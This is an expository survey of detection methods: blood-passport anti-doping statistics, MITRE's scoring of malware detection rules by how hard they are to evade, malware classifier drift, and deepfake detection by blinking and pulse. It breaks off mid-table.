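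A reading outside the 99% range does not mean that the athlete is 99% likely to have doped, because that likelihood also depends on how common doping is. The same is true of detecting deepfakes and computer break-ins. If the passport flags 40% of doped athletes and 1% of clean ones, 88% of its flags are correct when 15% of athletes dope, but only 29% when 1% do. Dragčević and colleagues describe a scale on which a probability of 99.8% or more means "practically proved doping". That label is misleading if the probability measures only how rare the reading is among clean athletes.

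*Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* describes the disputed case of a medalist whose passport contained 43 valid samples from about seven and a half years. Two hemoglobin readings and two reticulocyte readings fell outside the athlete's personal limits, one of the hemoglobin readings because of a legal blood donation. None was outside the normal range for the population. The passport exists to find values that are unusual for one person even if they are normal for other people, although the article treats the normal population range as a point in the athlete's favor.

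The number of tests is a stronger reason for caution. With 99% limits, a clean athlete who gives 43 samples has about a 35% chance of at least one abnormal hemoglobin reading. A single outlier in a long record is therefore weak evidence unless the surrounding readings fit a known doping pattern.

Authorities can also use a suspicious profile to decide whom to test for drugs. *Detection of EPO doping and blood doping* (Schumacher, Saugy and colleagues, 2012) describes this as an alternative to punishing the athlete on the profile alone. Authorities can then act on weaker evidence, because a false alarm leads only to an extra test.

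### How much doping the passport catches

Pottgiesser, Sottas and colleagues (2011), in *Detection of autologous blood doping with adaptively evaluated biomarkers of doping*, tested the model on transfusions of a person's own blood. They simulated a 42-week cycling season with 21 volunteers, eleven of whom received several transfusions. An investigator who did not know who was receiving transfusions chose when to take up to ten blood samples from each volunteer.

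The model found an abnormal series of OFF-scores in four of the eleven (36%) and an abnormal series of hemoglobin readings in three (27%). Combining all the tests gave a recall of 82% at best. None of the ten controls had an abnormal series, but with so few people the false positive rate could still be as high as about 26%.

The passport does much worse on smaller transfusions. In *Hepcidin and Erythroferrone Complement the Athlete Biological Passport*, Breenfeldt Andersen, Bejder and colleagues (2022) took blood from 24 volunteers and returned some of the red cells four weeks later, with another 24 volunteers as controls. At a 1% false positive rate, the OFF-score caught at most about 58% of the volunteers after the donation and about 9% after the reinfusion. Even so, volunteers who did a time trial performed 6.4% better a day after the reinfusion.

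The donation was easier to detect because it removed more red cells than the volunteers later received, and the body takes weeks to replace them. A test just before a race may come too late, so authorities also need samples from the training period.

Very small doses of EPO are also difficult to detect. In 2011 Michael Ashenden and colleagues reported that volunteers could take such doses for weeks without the passport software flagging their profiles. The doses raised the number of red cells too gradually to take the markers outside each person's limits. The urine test also has trouble with these doses because they are detectable for only a short time.

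### Deterrence and the amount of doping

Even a passport that misses many athletes who dope could be useful if it makes them dope less, because they have to accept a smaller benefit to stay within their limits. Lewis and colleagues cite an estimate that some professional cyclists in the mid-1990s received up to four bags of blood, which would have raised the total hemoglobin in their bodies by about 25%, or 240 grams. In an experiment with small doses of EPO, the gain was about 80 grams, a third as much, but it still raised the volunteers' maximum oxygen uptake substantially.

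The evidence that athletes have reduced their doping is mostly indirect. Schumacher and colleagues reported in 2012 that blood data from federations using the passport showed "encouraging signs" of a decline in doping. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* counts more than 180 rule violations since the passport was introduced. *Application of the Athlete's Performance Passport for Doping Control* reports that the passport led to more positive tests for EPO and similar drugs because it helped authorities decide whom to test.

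Lewis and colleagues also cite an analysis of positive tests for these drugs, in which 43% came from the first sample the athlete had ever given, and the rate declined with further testing. Deterrence could explain the decline, but so could the early removal of careless dopers, or athletes learning when tests were likely.

Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020) tried to measure the effect directly in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*. Athletics adopted the passport in 2011. Officials took blood from every athlete at the world championships in Daegu in 2011 and Moscow in 2013, 3,683 samples in all. The researchers used the Abnormal Blood Profile Score, which combines seven blood measurements and tends to be higher in athletes who dope.

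They estimated how many athletes had doped, rather than identifying individuals, by comparing the distribution of scores with two simulated populations, one entirely clean and one in which everybody took low doses of EPO. Pooling scores this way can reveal doping even when no single profile would prove it. For example, if the average score were −1.0 in the clean population and 0 in the doped one, an observed average of −0.8 would suggest that about 20% had doped.

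The estimates for endurance athletes were as follows:

| Group | Daegu, 2011 | Moscow, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18% | 15% |
| Women | 22% | 12% |
| Men | 15% | 17% |
| Country N | 74% | 9% |
| Country L | 0% | 27% |

The decline was not statistically significant overall, and neither were the changes among all women or all men. Two countries had a significant decline and one had a significant increase, but each of these estimates is based on only 16 to 31 athletes per championship. The 95% confidence interval for Country N in 2011 runs from 48% to 99%.

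The comparison may also have hidden part of a real decline in doping. Scores in Moscow averaged 0.16 lower than in Daegu. Faiss and colleagues found no biological reason for the shift and corrected for it, but less doping would also lower scores. They had little information about time at altitude and had to assume how many athletes had trained there. Every athlete was subject to the new system, so there was no comparison group.

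Other methods give very different figures. An anonymous survey at the Daegu championships put doping at 44%, while fewer than 2% of laboratory tests worldwide are positive. The survey covered all kinds of doping and depended on athletes understanding the question and answering honestly. Laboratory tests miss anyone whose drug has already left the body. We can't tell from either figure how many blood dopers the passport misses.

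### Altitude and diluted blood

Many endurance athletes train at altitude, where thin air makes the body produce more of its own EPO. Hemoglobin concentration rises within days because the blood loses fluid, and total hemoglobin increases after about seven to ten days. Dragčević and colleagues cite a combined analysis of several studies in which the rise in concentration leveled off at 9.4 g/L after 1,000 kilometer-hours of exposure, equivalent to about 17 days at 2,500 meters. Concentration returned to normal within two weeks of descent.

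A rise of this size makes false alarms much more likely. For the athlete in the earlier example, the chance of a reading above 159 would increase from 0.5% to about 20%. The model can allow for altitude given the right information, but a wider range also makes it harder to detect an athlete who takes EPO during a training camp. Lewis and colleagues cite one study in which EPO and low oxygen together had a larger effect than either alone.

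The amount of fluid in the blood is also a problem because hemoglobin is measured as a concentration. An athlete with 900 grams of hemoglobin in 6 liters of blood has a concentration of 150 g/L. If training increases the volume to 6.4 liters, the concentration falls to 141 g/L, although no hemoglobin has been lost. A transfusion that adds 60 grams, about the content of one bag, would bring it back to 150 g/L.

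Operation Aderlass, a German and Austrian investigation in 2019, found that some athletes had hidden transfusions by diluting their blood, either by drinking large amounts of fluid or by injecting saline. Dilution does not change the reticulocyte percentage, however, because it affects young and old cells equally. An athlete who dilutes their blood after a transfusion may therefore have a normal hemoglobin reading but suspiciously few reticulocytes.

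Innocent changes may cause less trouble in practice than these examples suggest. In *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables*, Astolfi, Crettaz von Roten and colleagues (2021) found that changes in training load significantly affected elite cyclists' hemoglobin concentration, probably by changing fluid volume. But every reading stayed within the rider's personal limits. *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport*, a review of such influences, calls the current approach "rather robust".

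### New markers and models

Researchers have tried to improve recall by measuring other effects of blood doping. Breenfeldt Andersen and colleagues tested two hormones involved in the body's use of iron, hepcidin and erythroferrone. Hepcidin alone caught 30% of the volunteers, and erythroferrone alone caught 61%. Combined with the existing passport markers, they caught 83% after the small transfusion, counting a volunteer as caught if any sample was abnormal. But combining the tests also raises the false positive rate above the 1% of each separate test. Lewis and colleagues caution that both hormones vary considerably between people and over time, and that permitted iron supplements may affect them.

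Krumm and colleagues reviewed 63 studies of possible markers, many of them proteins or RNA, the molecules that carry instructions from genes. Some RNA markers respond to both EPO and transfusions, but in one comparison, microRNA (short RNA that regulates genes) did not reveal transfusions for much longer than the existing markers did. Exercise and altitude can also change RNA levels.

Measuring the total mass of hemoglobin would avoid the problem of diluted blood. The established method requires athletes to inhale a small amount of carbon monoxide, and authorities decided it was too difficult to use for practical and ethical reasons. Schumacher and colleagues instead proposed correcting concentrations for changes in fluid volume. According to Dragčević and colleagues, the passport still lacked an adequate method for making this correction as of 2024.

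Statistical models can also make better use of existing measurements. The standard approach checks each marker separately, so it can miss an unusual combination of two markers that normally rise and fall together if each is within its range. Eleftheriou and colleagues built a model that accounts for the relationships between several steroid markers in urine. They tested it on 229 athletes and report better detection than with one marker at a time.

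The test could not show how many hidden dopers the new model would find. The 100 "normal" athletes were those who had never exceeded the existing limits, and the 29 confirmed dopers had each exceeded them in at least one sample. An athlete who had doped without exceeding the limits would have been in the normal group, and if the new model had flagged that athlete, the result would have counted as an error.

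Performance might provide another baseline, since athletes dope to improve it. Montagna and Hopker (2018), in *A Bayesian Approach for the Use of Athlete Performance Data Within Anti-doping*, analyzed the 2012 results of 352 shot-putters, 13 of whom had a doping conviction at some point in their careers. They trained a model on 300 athletes and tested it on the other 52. Its AUC was 0.97, but only two athletes in the test group had convictions, and the model classified both as clean because they scored below its threshold. Montagna and Hopker suggest using such a model to choose whom to test, since a very good result is not evidence of wrongdoing.

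### Drug tests at night

By 2025 the passport was mandatory in high-risk endurance sports. Lewis and colleagues note that the rules also require a minimum number of tests for EPO and similar drugs, and that even the best analysis depends on taking the sample at the right time. Cycling's usual testing hours are 6 a.m. to 11 p.m., leaving a seven-hour gap. When a small dose is detectable for only 12 to 18 hours, that gap can cover much of the detection window.

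During the 2026 Tour de France, the International Testing Agency, which runs cycling's anti-doping program, began testing some riders at night. *Agency carrying out early-morning doping tests on the Tour says correct procedures* (Pugmire, 2026) reported that the agency woke two of the leading riders at 2 a.m. and 5 a.m. and said it had followed the correct procedures. A judge in Paris had authorized the tests before the race. According to BikeRadar's *UCI defends nighttime anti-doping tests at Tour de France* (2026), the procedure resembles a search warrant and requires "serious and consistent suspicions". An authorization permits a test but does not establish that anyone has doped.

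The riders' union asked whether the tests were worth waking riders at night during a race and called for respect for their health and fundamental rights. Jonathan Vaughters, a team manager and former rider, argued that night tests are effective at preventing the use of very small doses, and said that his team would have failed them in 2001. The UCI acknowledged the burden on riders and called the tests an exceptional measure. Its president, David Lappartient, defended them again in December (Challis, 2026, *UCI President David Lappartient affirms role of night-time testing*).

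## Ranking evidence by what it costs an attacker to change, 2013–2026

An attacker can change some evidence of a computer attack in seconds, but other evidence comes from steps the attack requires. In a 2013 blog post, *The Pyramid of Pain*, security specialist David Bianco ranked the main kinds of evidence by how hard they are for an attacker to change. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, later turned his ranking into a scoring system. The ranking implies that a program's behavior should remain useful as evidence for longer than its code, but experiments with malware only partly support this.

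### The Pyramid of Pain

Bianco was responding to a report by the security company Mandiant on a hacking group with suspected links to the Chinese military. Many defenders were searching their networks for the domain names listed in the report, but he saw much less interest in an appendix on the traces left by more than forty of the group's tools.

He argued that the point of detecting something is to respond to it. If defenders quickly block whatever they detect, the attacker has to replace it, and the "pain" is the cost of doing so. His pyramid has six levels, here from the cheapest to the most expensive:

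| Evidence | What the attacker must do once defenders block it |
|---|---|
| File hashes | Change a single bit of the file |
| IP addresses (numerical network addresses) | Use another address, which an anonymizing service may do automatically |
| Domain names | Register and host a new name, which may take a day or two to work everywhere |
| Traces on the network or the victim's computer, such as an oddly spelled label that a tool sends to websites | Work out what gave the tool away, then reconfigure or recompile it |
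| Tools | Find or write another tool and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning how the attacker works | Learn new ways of working |

Evidence ranks higher the better it withstands changes, whatever its technical form. Bianco puts ordinary hashes at the bottom but "fuzzy" hashes, which remain similar when a file changes slightly, at the level of tools.

The ranking concerns how attackers adapt, but drift can also remove evidence that is hard for them to change, for example when a software update changes how every program performs some task. Evidence that is easy to change may also last for years if the attacker never learns that anyone is using it.

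### Turning the pyramid into a score

MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalog of the techniques that attackers use. In 2023 its Center for Threat-Informed Defense released Summiting the Pyramid, a method for scoring detection rules by how hard they are to evade. It applies to "observables", which are events that a defender can see, and has five levels:

1. Short-lived values, such as file names, hashes and IP addresses.
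2. Features of a tool that the attacker brings along and may be able to modify.
3. Features of a tool that was already on the victim's system, which the attacker has less control over.
4. Actions that are unavoidable in some ways of carrying out a technique, so that evasion requires a substantially different approach.
5. Actions that are unavoidable in every way of carrying it out.

A letter shows where the data come from: A for applications and their libraries, U for user mode, and K for the kernel, the core of the operating system. Ordinary programs run in user mode, outside the kernel, and ask it for services, often through shared libraries. An attacker can bypass a library and make a lower-level request directly, so a sensor that monitors only the library misses the request. Data from the kernel are the hardest to avoid. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes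 a separate scale for network traffic, which ranks evidence from message headers above evidence from message contents, because attackers can disguise the contents.

A rule that requires several observables at once gets the score of the weakest, because an attacker needs to change only one. For example, one rule looks for a program named adfind.exe running with certain options. AdFind is a tool for searching a network's directory of users and computers. Its options are at level 2, but anyone can rename the file, so the rule scores 1U. The Center raises the score to 2U by checking the original name stored inside the program, which an attacker can change only by editing or recompiling the program.

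### Detecting a new scheduled task

Attackers use Windows scheduled tasks, which run a program automatically at a chosen time, to launch their own software. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Scheduled Task/Job* starts from a public rule that looks for the Windows program schtasks.exe running with the option "/create". The option is at level 3 because schtasks comes with Windows and attackers do not have its source code. But the rule also relies on the program's name, and attackers can copy the program and rename the copy, so the whole rule scores 1K.

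An attacker can also create a scheduled task without using schtasks. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) lists other methods, including PowerShell (a Windows scripting tool) and direct changes to the registry (the database where Windows keeps its settings). A rule that looks only for the schtasks command misses these methods.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense therefore looks for the records that a new scheduled task leaves in Windows itself. A rule that reports new files in the system's Tasks folder scores 5U. A rule that monitors the registry entries for tasks scores 5K, but it must also report changed values and renamed entries, because an attacker could otherwise take over an existing entry. Windows can also log the creation of a task as event 4698, which the Center's *Definitions* describes as harder to evade than a check of the command line.

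Evidence can only be called "unavoidable" across the implementations that somebody has thought of. The Center treats the new file as common to all of them, but an attacker who writes to the registry directly might not create one. The letters are also open to dispute, because the AdFind example assigns the log of new processes to user mode while the scheduled-task example assigns the same log to the kernel.

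### Unavoidable but ordinary actions

A more immediate problem is that the rule about new files produces many false positives. Administrators and software installers also create scheduled tasks, which leave the same records as an attacker's. The original rule was easier to evade partly because it was narrower.

Version 2 of the method, released in 2024, addressed this with exclusions. Adams and colleagues recommend finding observables that appear however an attacker carries out the technique, choosing the set most specific to malicious activity, and then excluding known harmless cases. The exclusions should depend on details that are hard to change, or attackers can use them to evade detection. For instance, the original scheduled-task rule ignores tasks created by Windows's own system accounts, so it misses an attacker who controls one of those accounts.

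Exclusions do not help when the malicious and harmless actions are identical. Looking up a computer's network settings is a technique in ATT&CK, but it is also routine troubleshooting. Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar (2025), in *Ambiguous Techniques*, call a technique ambiguous if its observable characteristics do not reveal the intent behind it. Version 3, released in May 2025, therefore added three kinds of context:

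- Intelligence about threats to the organization or its industry, which is most useful before an attacker has got in.
- Other techniques that occur before, during or after the action.
- Details of the action itself: who did it, what exactly they did, when, and where in the network.

Questions about when and where often require a baseline. A method that first looked for evidence common to all attacks therefore had to bring back the individual profiles used in early anomaly detection.

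To use the surrounding actions, a defender can require a specific chain of dependent steps or count how many different suspicious actions involve the same user or computer. Suppose each of five ordinary actions occurs independently on 10% of an organization's 10,000 computers each day. An alert for any of them would flag about 4,100 computers a day, while an alert for at least three would flag about 86. An attacker who avoided one or two of the five but performed the rest would still trigger the second alert. In practice the actions are not independent, because an administrator investigating a fault may do several in a row. A patient attacker can also spread them over several days or accounts.

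Later work scores these qualities separately. Cunningham and Feffer (2026), in *Context to Confidence*, rate each source of log data on six measures, including how hard it is to evade, how much data it generates and how much context it provides. Feffer adds "implementation coverage", so if a technique has eight known implementations and a set of rules detects two, the coverage is 2/8. Two organizations may both mark a technique as covered even though one would miss most of its implementations.

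All these scores are based largely on expert judgment about what is hard to change, and they do not measure how long a rule keeps working.

### How malware classifiers age

Malware classifiers provide some measurements, because researchers can train them on old programs and test them on newer ones. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, did this with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

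F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

They tested two published classifiers. Drebin looks in an app's files for items such as permissions and calls to particular system functions. MamaDroid models patterns of calls between functions. When they mixed all three years and split the apps at random, Drebin's F1 was 0.91 and MamaDroid's was 0.83. When they trained on 2014 and tested on 2015 and 2016, the scores were 0.58 and 0.32. Random splitting had inflated the scores because malware comes in families of similar programs, and a random split usually puts some members of each family in the training data.

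An unrealistically high share of malware in the data can hide a detector's aging. With 90% malware in both the training and test sets, MamaDroid scored 0.96 even when trained on older apps and tested on newer ones, but flagging every app as malware would have scored 0.95.

The way a classifier uses its evidence also affects how it ages. A neural network using the same features as Drebin averaged 0.64 over the two test years, although Drebin did better in the first few months. Drift also varies with the type of malware. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended study of 259,230 apps, also examined Windows programs and PDF files and found less drift there than on Android.

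### What goes out of date

A classifier can age because the features it checks disappear or because they no longer mean the same thing. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Is It Overkill?*, separated these causes using about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021. They selected 20,000 features from the first three months and compared three approaches:

1. Train a classifier once and never update it.
2. Retrain it every month on the latest three months of apps, but keep the original 20,000 features.
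3. Retrain it every month and also choose new features.

The classifier that was never updated got steadily worse, mainly because it relied on outdated information about how common each feature was in malicious and harmless apps. The other two stayed accurate and performed almost identically, though the one using the original features did slightly better in later years. By the end of 2021, only about 2,100 of those features still appeared in any recent app, but they were enough to keep it accurate. Tests on two years of Windows programs gave a similar result.

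This suggests that defenders need new labels more than new kinds of evidence. But Chen and colleagues assumed that correct labels for every app would be available each month. When they used less accurate labels with classifiers that learn continuously, updating the features began to matter. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues studied nine years of Android malware in *Fast & Furious* (2022) and reached a different conclusion. Their system updated both its classifier and its feature extractor, and it beat earlier methods by 22 percentage points of F1 on one dataset and 9 on another. But those methods also differed in other ways, so the gain does not show how much the new features contributed.

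### Does behavior last longer?

Static features come from a program's files, and behavioral features come from running it. If behavior is harder to change, a classifier that uses it should age more slowly. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, tested this on 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. For each app they collected static features, a record of its behavior in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and the structure of calls between its functions. They trained on apps from 2013 and tested on later ones. These are the results for LightGBM, one of six types of classifier they used:

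| Evidence | F1, 2014 | F1, 2018–2025 | AUC, 2014 | AUC, 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Behavior | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Call structure | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Best combination | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

Behavior was less accurate than static features at the start and lost more of its ability to rank malware above harmless apps. In the later period, static features had a higher AUC than behavior with all six types of classifier and a higher F1 with four of them. F1 scores varied widely from year to year, so small differences mean little. The advantage of combining evidence is also uncertain, because the table shows the combination that did best on the test data, and its AUC was still lower than with static features alone.

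These results are evidence against the general claim that behavioral features last longer, but they do not refute Bianco's pyramid. The "behavioral" features included domain names, file paths and command strings, most of which are easy to change. The static features included permissions, which an app may need in order to do harm. For example, an app that steals text messages has to be able to read them. Whether a feature is static or behavioral is therefore a poor guide to its position in the pyramid.

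Harmless apps also changed more than malware did, especially in their call structure, so a classifier can become less accurate over time even if malware authors do nothing new.

Other comparisons favor detectors based on behavior. Ceschin and colleagues cite one that used 52 measures of how running apps access sensitive data. Its developers found that it remained stable for five years, compared with two for MamaDroid. MamaDroid's developers had reported at least five years for it, so such figures depend heavily on the test.

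*Moirae* (2026) describes an AI agent that judges an app from its behavior without being trained on a malware collection. On apps from 2017 to 2021, its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%. The accuracy of one conventional classifier, trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92% to 62%. The comparison is probably unfair to the older methods, because a language model available in 2026 was probably trained on text written after 2021, including descriptions of the same malware. The agent's recall also fell to about 77% on apps from 2021, partly because some apps did nothing malicious during the test.

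### Sandboxes and real computers

Malware that behaves well under observation is a general problem for behavioral detection. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, measured how well results from sandboxes carry over to real computers. An antivirus company had recorded about a million runs of 26,000 programs on its customers' Windows machines in 2018. About 900 of the programs were malware that its other defenses had not identified. The researchers compared these records with sandbox records from the same period, always testing on programs that appeared after those in the training data. At a 1% false positive rate, the best results were:

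| Training records | Test records | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | About 95% |
| Sandbox | Real computers | About 17% |
| Real computers | Real computers | About 49% |

Even the two lower figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers used test results to choose among versions of each classifier.

Part of the gap arises because antivirus products run behavioral detectors last, after signatures and other quick checks have removed the easy cases. When Kaya and colleagues gave the sandbox test a similarly difficult mix of programs, recall fell from 95% to about 60%.

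The classifiers also learned misleading cues from the sandboxes. Much malware stops early if it detects a sandbox, which leaves a very short record, so the classifiers learned to treat short records as a sign of malware. That cue does not work on real computers, where the malware keeps running. It came from how the programs were tested, much as a generator artifact comes from how content is produced. Related programs also behaved very similarly in a sandbox, while a single program could behave quite differently on different customers' computers.

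This loss of accuracy appears as soon as the detector is installed, so it is not decay. Training the classifiers to give consistent answers across runs of the same program, along with other improvements, raised recall only from 17% to 22% for those trained in sandboxes and from 49% to 52% for those trained on real computers.

### If code becomes cheap to rewrite

Bianco's ranking reflects how much effort changes took human attackers in 2013, and AI systems that write software could alter that. Polymorphic malware had already made new file hashes almost effortless to produce. A language model could also rewrite the way a tool communicates or produce a different tool for the same job, which Bianco expected to take an attacker real time in research, development and training. Evidence about particular tools would then become outdated sooner than its place in the pyramid suggests.

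Evidence at level 5 should hold up better. A scheduled task has to be recorded somewhere for Windows to run it, whether a person or an AI wrote the malware. But AI might also help attackers find implementations that defenders have not listed, and these could avoid an action that defenders thought was unavoidable. Feffer reports that MITRE used a language model to build its catalog of implementations from ATT&CK and a public collection of attack tests. Attackers could use a similar process to look for gaps in that catalog.

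## Blinking and pulse as signs of a fake face, 2018–2026

Deepfake researchers also wanted evidence that forgers would find hard to change, so they looked to the human body. A living person blinks and has a pulse, whatever software the forger uses. But a lack of blinking was a reliable sign of a deepfake for only about a year. Some deepfakes also turned out to have a realistic pulse, although pulse had seemed likely to last longer as a test because a synthetic face has no blood flow. Detectors designed to look for a pulse may also be responding to something else.

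### Why early deepfakes did not blink

In early 2018, a program called DeepFake became publicly available. It was trained on many images of a person's face and put that face onto somebody else in a video. Li and colleagues attributed the lack of blinking in these videos to the shortage of closed eyes in the training images. People at rest blink about 17 times a minute, and each blink lasts 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, so a photograph taken at a random moment has roughly a 7.5% chance of catching one. The share among published photographs is much lower because photographers don't usually publish pictures of people with their eyes shut, as Lyu explained in *Detecting 'Deepfake' Videos in the Blink of an Eye*.

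A low blink rate does not prove that a video is fake. People blink more in conversation and much less while reading, and Li and colleagues pointed out that politicians on camera are often reading.

### Counting blinks

Their detector worked as follows:

1. Find the face in each frame and locate landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose.
2. Rotate and scale the face so that the eyes are level and the face is always about the same size. Otherwise a nod might look like a movement of the eyelids.
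3. Cut out a rectangle around each eye.
4. Estimate the probability that the eye is closed. One neural network summarizes how the eye looks in the current frame, and a second combines this summary with information from earlier frames.
5. Count a blink when the probability rises above 0.5 for fewer than seven frames, then compare the number of blinks per minute with a normal rate.

Earlier frames help when the eye is too small to judge from a single frame. For example, if a blink has just ended, the eye is probably open in the next few frames.

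Li and colleagues trained the system on 1,193 images of closed eyes, 1,232 images of open eyes and 40 videos of about 30 seconds each. They tested it on ten more videos containing 32 blinks. It distinguished closed eyes from open ones with an AUC of 0.99. A network that looked at each frame separately reached 0.98, so the system's memory of earlier frames added little. The ratio of the eye's height to its width reached 0.79. All three figures measure how well the methods recognized closed eyes in genuine videos, not how well they detected deepfakes.

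The only test on deepfakes appeared in the conference version of the paper in December 2018. Li and colleagues collected 49 interview and presentation clips, averaging about ten seconds each, and made a deepfake from each one. The detector counted 34.1 blinks a minute in the originals and 3.4 in the fakes. Every fake fell below 10 blinks a minute, which the researchers took as the normal rate.

This test used only about eight minutes of fake video, all from one program. The paper does not report how many genuine clips fell below 10 blinks a minute, so the false positive rate is unknown. A ten-second clip with one blink has a rate of 6 a minute, which is below that cutoff, yet the paper treats gaps of up to ten seconds between blinks as normal. Lyu's 2018 article gave a detection rate of over 95% but no false positive rate.

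### When deepfakes began to blink

Li and colleagues did not expect the cue to last. In the first version of their paper, in June 2018, they warned that "sophisticated forgers" could already create realistic blinking with better models, more training data or editing afterwards. In his article, Lyu suggested that forgers could do this by including photographs of closed eyes in the training data or by training on video. In their conference slides that December, Li and colleagues wrote that forgery technology "catches up quickly" and argued only that their discovery would make deepfakes harder to produce.

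*Deep Video Portraits* (2018), which appeared a month before the blinking paper, described a system that transferred head pose, facial expression and eye motion from one actor to another. The missing blinks were therefore a flaw in a popular program and its training data, not an unavoidable property of synthetic faces.

In a popular story, forgers read the paper and fixed the flaw almost immediately. The newspaper explainer *What is a deepfake?* says that "no sooner had the research been published, than deepfakes appeared with blinking". The story goes back to an October 2018 Wired article, which the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted that month (Schneier, 2018, *Detecting Fake Videos*). According to the article, a few weeks after Lyu's team put a draft online, they received anonymous emails with links to deepfakes whose subjects blinked more normally.

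This is good evidence that blinking deepfakes existed by October 2018, but not that the paper caused them. The makers may have been responding to the detector, which would be adaptation, or they may have switched from photographs to video frames to get better results, which would be drift.

Later work on generators shows why the blinking cue would probably have disappeared anyway. *EyeBAG* (2023) notes that images of closed eyes were still relatively uncommon in training data. Its developers generated artificial closed-eye images, and face-swapping models trained with them produced better results, especially around the eyes. *CP-EB* (2023) describes a talking-face generator that lets users control blinking.

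In September 2023 the University at Buffalo, in *How to stop AI deepfakes from sinking society — and science*, described mismatched blinking as a problem generators had since fixed. In 2024 CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, still recommended checking videos for unnatural blinking or flickering around the eyes. In January 2026 Lyu reported on the University at Buffalo's website that current video models produce stable faces without the flicker and distortions around the eyes that once gave deepfakes away.

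Lyu's group had meanwhile moved on to other cues. *Fighting AI Synthesized Fake Media* (Lyu, 2021) lists inconsistent head poses, distortions from fitting the face into the video, irregular pupils, and reflections that differ between the two eyes.

### How a camera measures a pulse

The blinking paper also suggested looking for breathing and pulse. Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, and each heartbeat briefly increases the amount of blood in the skin, so the skin changes color slightly with every beat. People can't normally see the change, but a camera can record it. Measuring this change from video is called remote photoplethysmography (rPPG).

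Software first averages the red, green and blue values over the skin in each frame, which reduces the noise from individual pixels. It then combines the three colors in a way that cancels changes in lighting. Harraq and Aldwairi (2026), in *Pulse or Provenance?*, give the formulas for a simple method called CHROM. Each color is first divided by its average over time, and then:

X = 3R − 2G

Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B

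signal = X − αY

Here α is the standard deviation of X divided by that of Y. Suppose α is 1 and a lamp becomes slightly brighter, raising all three colors from 1 to 1.01. X and Y both rise to 1.01, so the signal stays at zero. If a heartbeat instead lowers only green, from 1 to 0.999, X rises to 1.002 and Y falls to 0.999, so the signal rises to 0.003. A real heartbeat affects all three colors, but not equally, so part of its effect remains in the signal.

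Finally, the software looks for the strongest regular rhythm in the range of human heart rates, often 0.7 to 4 cycles per second (Hz), or 42 to 240 beats a minute. A rhythm of 1.2 Hz means 72 beats a minute.

### Pulse as a test for deepfakes

Several research groups built detectors on this principle. FakeCatcher, one of the best known, arranges signals from three regions of the face into image-like maps, which a neural network then classifies. DeepFakesON-Phys adapts a network originally designed to estimate heart rate. The developers of both reported high accuracy on collections of face swaps. The FakeCatcher paper argued that biological signals are "neither spatially nor temporally preserved in fake content", a passage The Independent quoted in *Strange blood flow is the secret to detecting deepfakes, new research suggests*.

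One early result did not fit this explanation. Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues (2025) point out in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* that FakeCatcher had separated real videos from fakes more effectively using frequencies between 4.68 and 15 Hz than using the range of human heart rates. Even the lowest of those frequencies corresponds to about 280 beats a minute, so the detector's most useful signal was probably not a heartbeat.

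### Face swaps can inherit a pulse

A face swap starts with a genuine video, called the driving video, and keeps its movements and expressions. Seibold and colleagues tested whether it also keeps the pulse. They filmed twelve people in a studio and measured the heart activity of some of them with sensors. They made 858 deepfakes by training a separate network for each pair of people, and another 32 with DeepFaceLive, a public program for swapping faces in real time.

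The deepfakes had a pulse resembling that of the person in the driving video. In genuine videos, the estimated heart rate differed from the measured one by an average of 1.80 beats a minute. The error was 1.85 for the first kind of deepfake and 3.24 for those made with DeepFaceLive. Nobody had added the pulse on purpose; Peter Eisert, one of the researchers, explained in *Deepfakes now come with a realistic heartbeat, making them harder to unmask* that small variations in skin tone carry over to the fake along with the facial motion.

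The match was not perfect, although the researchers' institute, Fraunhofer HHI (2025), announced that the heart rates "matched exactly". The median correlation between a deepfake's heart rate over time and that of its driving video was 0.89 for DeepFaceLive but only 0.55 for the other method. The pulse was also weaker in the fakes. In one recording, the background contained a rhythm of about 150 beats a minute, unrelated to any heartbeat. The true pulse was twice as strong as this noise in the genuine face but only about as strong in the fake, so the researchers subtracted the background signal before estimating the heart rate.

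Results on older public deepfakes were less consistent. For fakes from FaceForensics++, the correlation with the driving video ranged from −0.23 to 0.91. Seibold and colleagues note that much of the earlier research used low-quality videos, in which compression and noise can hide a pulse. A missing pulse may therefore be a better sign of poor video quality than of a fake face.

### Detecting fakes without a face

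Some fakes are made without a driving video, so no pulse can carry over from one. For instance, a talking-face generator animates a single photograph to match recorded speech. If pulse detectors work for the reason their designers give, they should do best on these fakes.

Harraq and Aldwairi tested this on FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF++, a collection of celebrity videos and fakes made with 22 methods. The people in their test videos did not appear in the Celeb-DF++ training data, and they used only the first 160 frames of every video so that length could not reveal which were fake. They compared simple color signals such as CHROM with RhythmFormer, a neural network designed to extract a pulse.

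On talking faces, RhythmFormer reached an AUC of 0.87 and CHROM reached 0.998. The cruder way of measuring a pulse was much better at detecting fakes, the opposite of what we would expect if the pulse were giving them away. The researchers then applied CHROM to the background, where there is no skin, and tried several other changes:

| CHROM signal (AUC) | Talking faces | Face reenactment | Face swaps | FaceForensics++ |
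|---|---|---|---|---|
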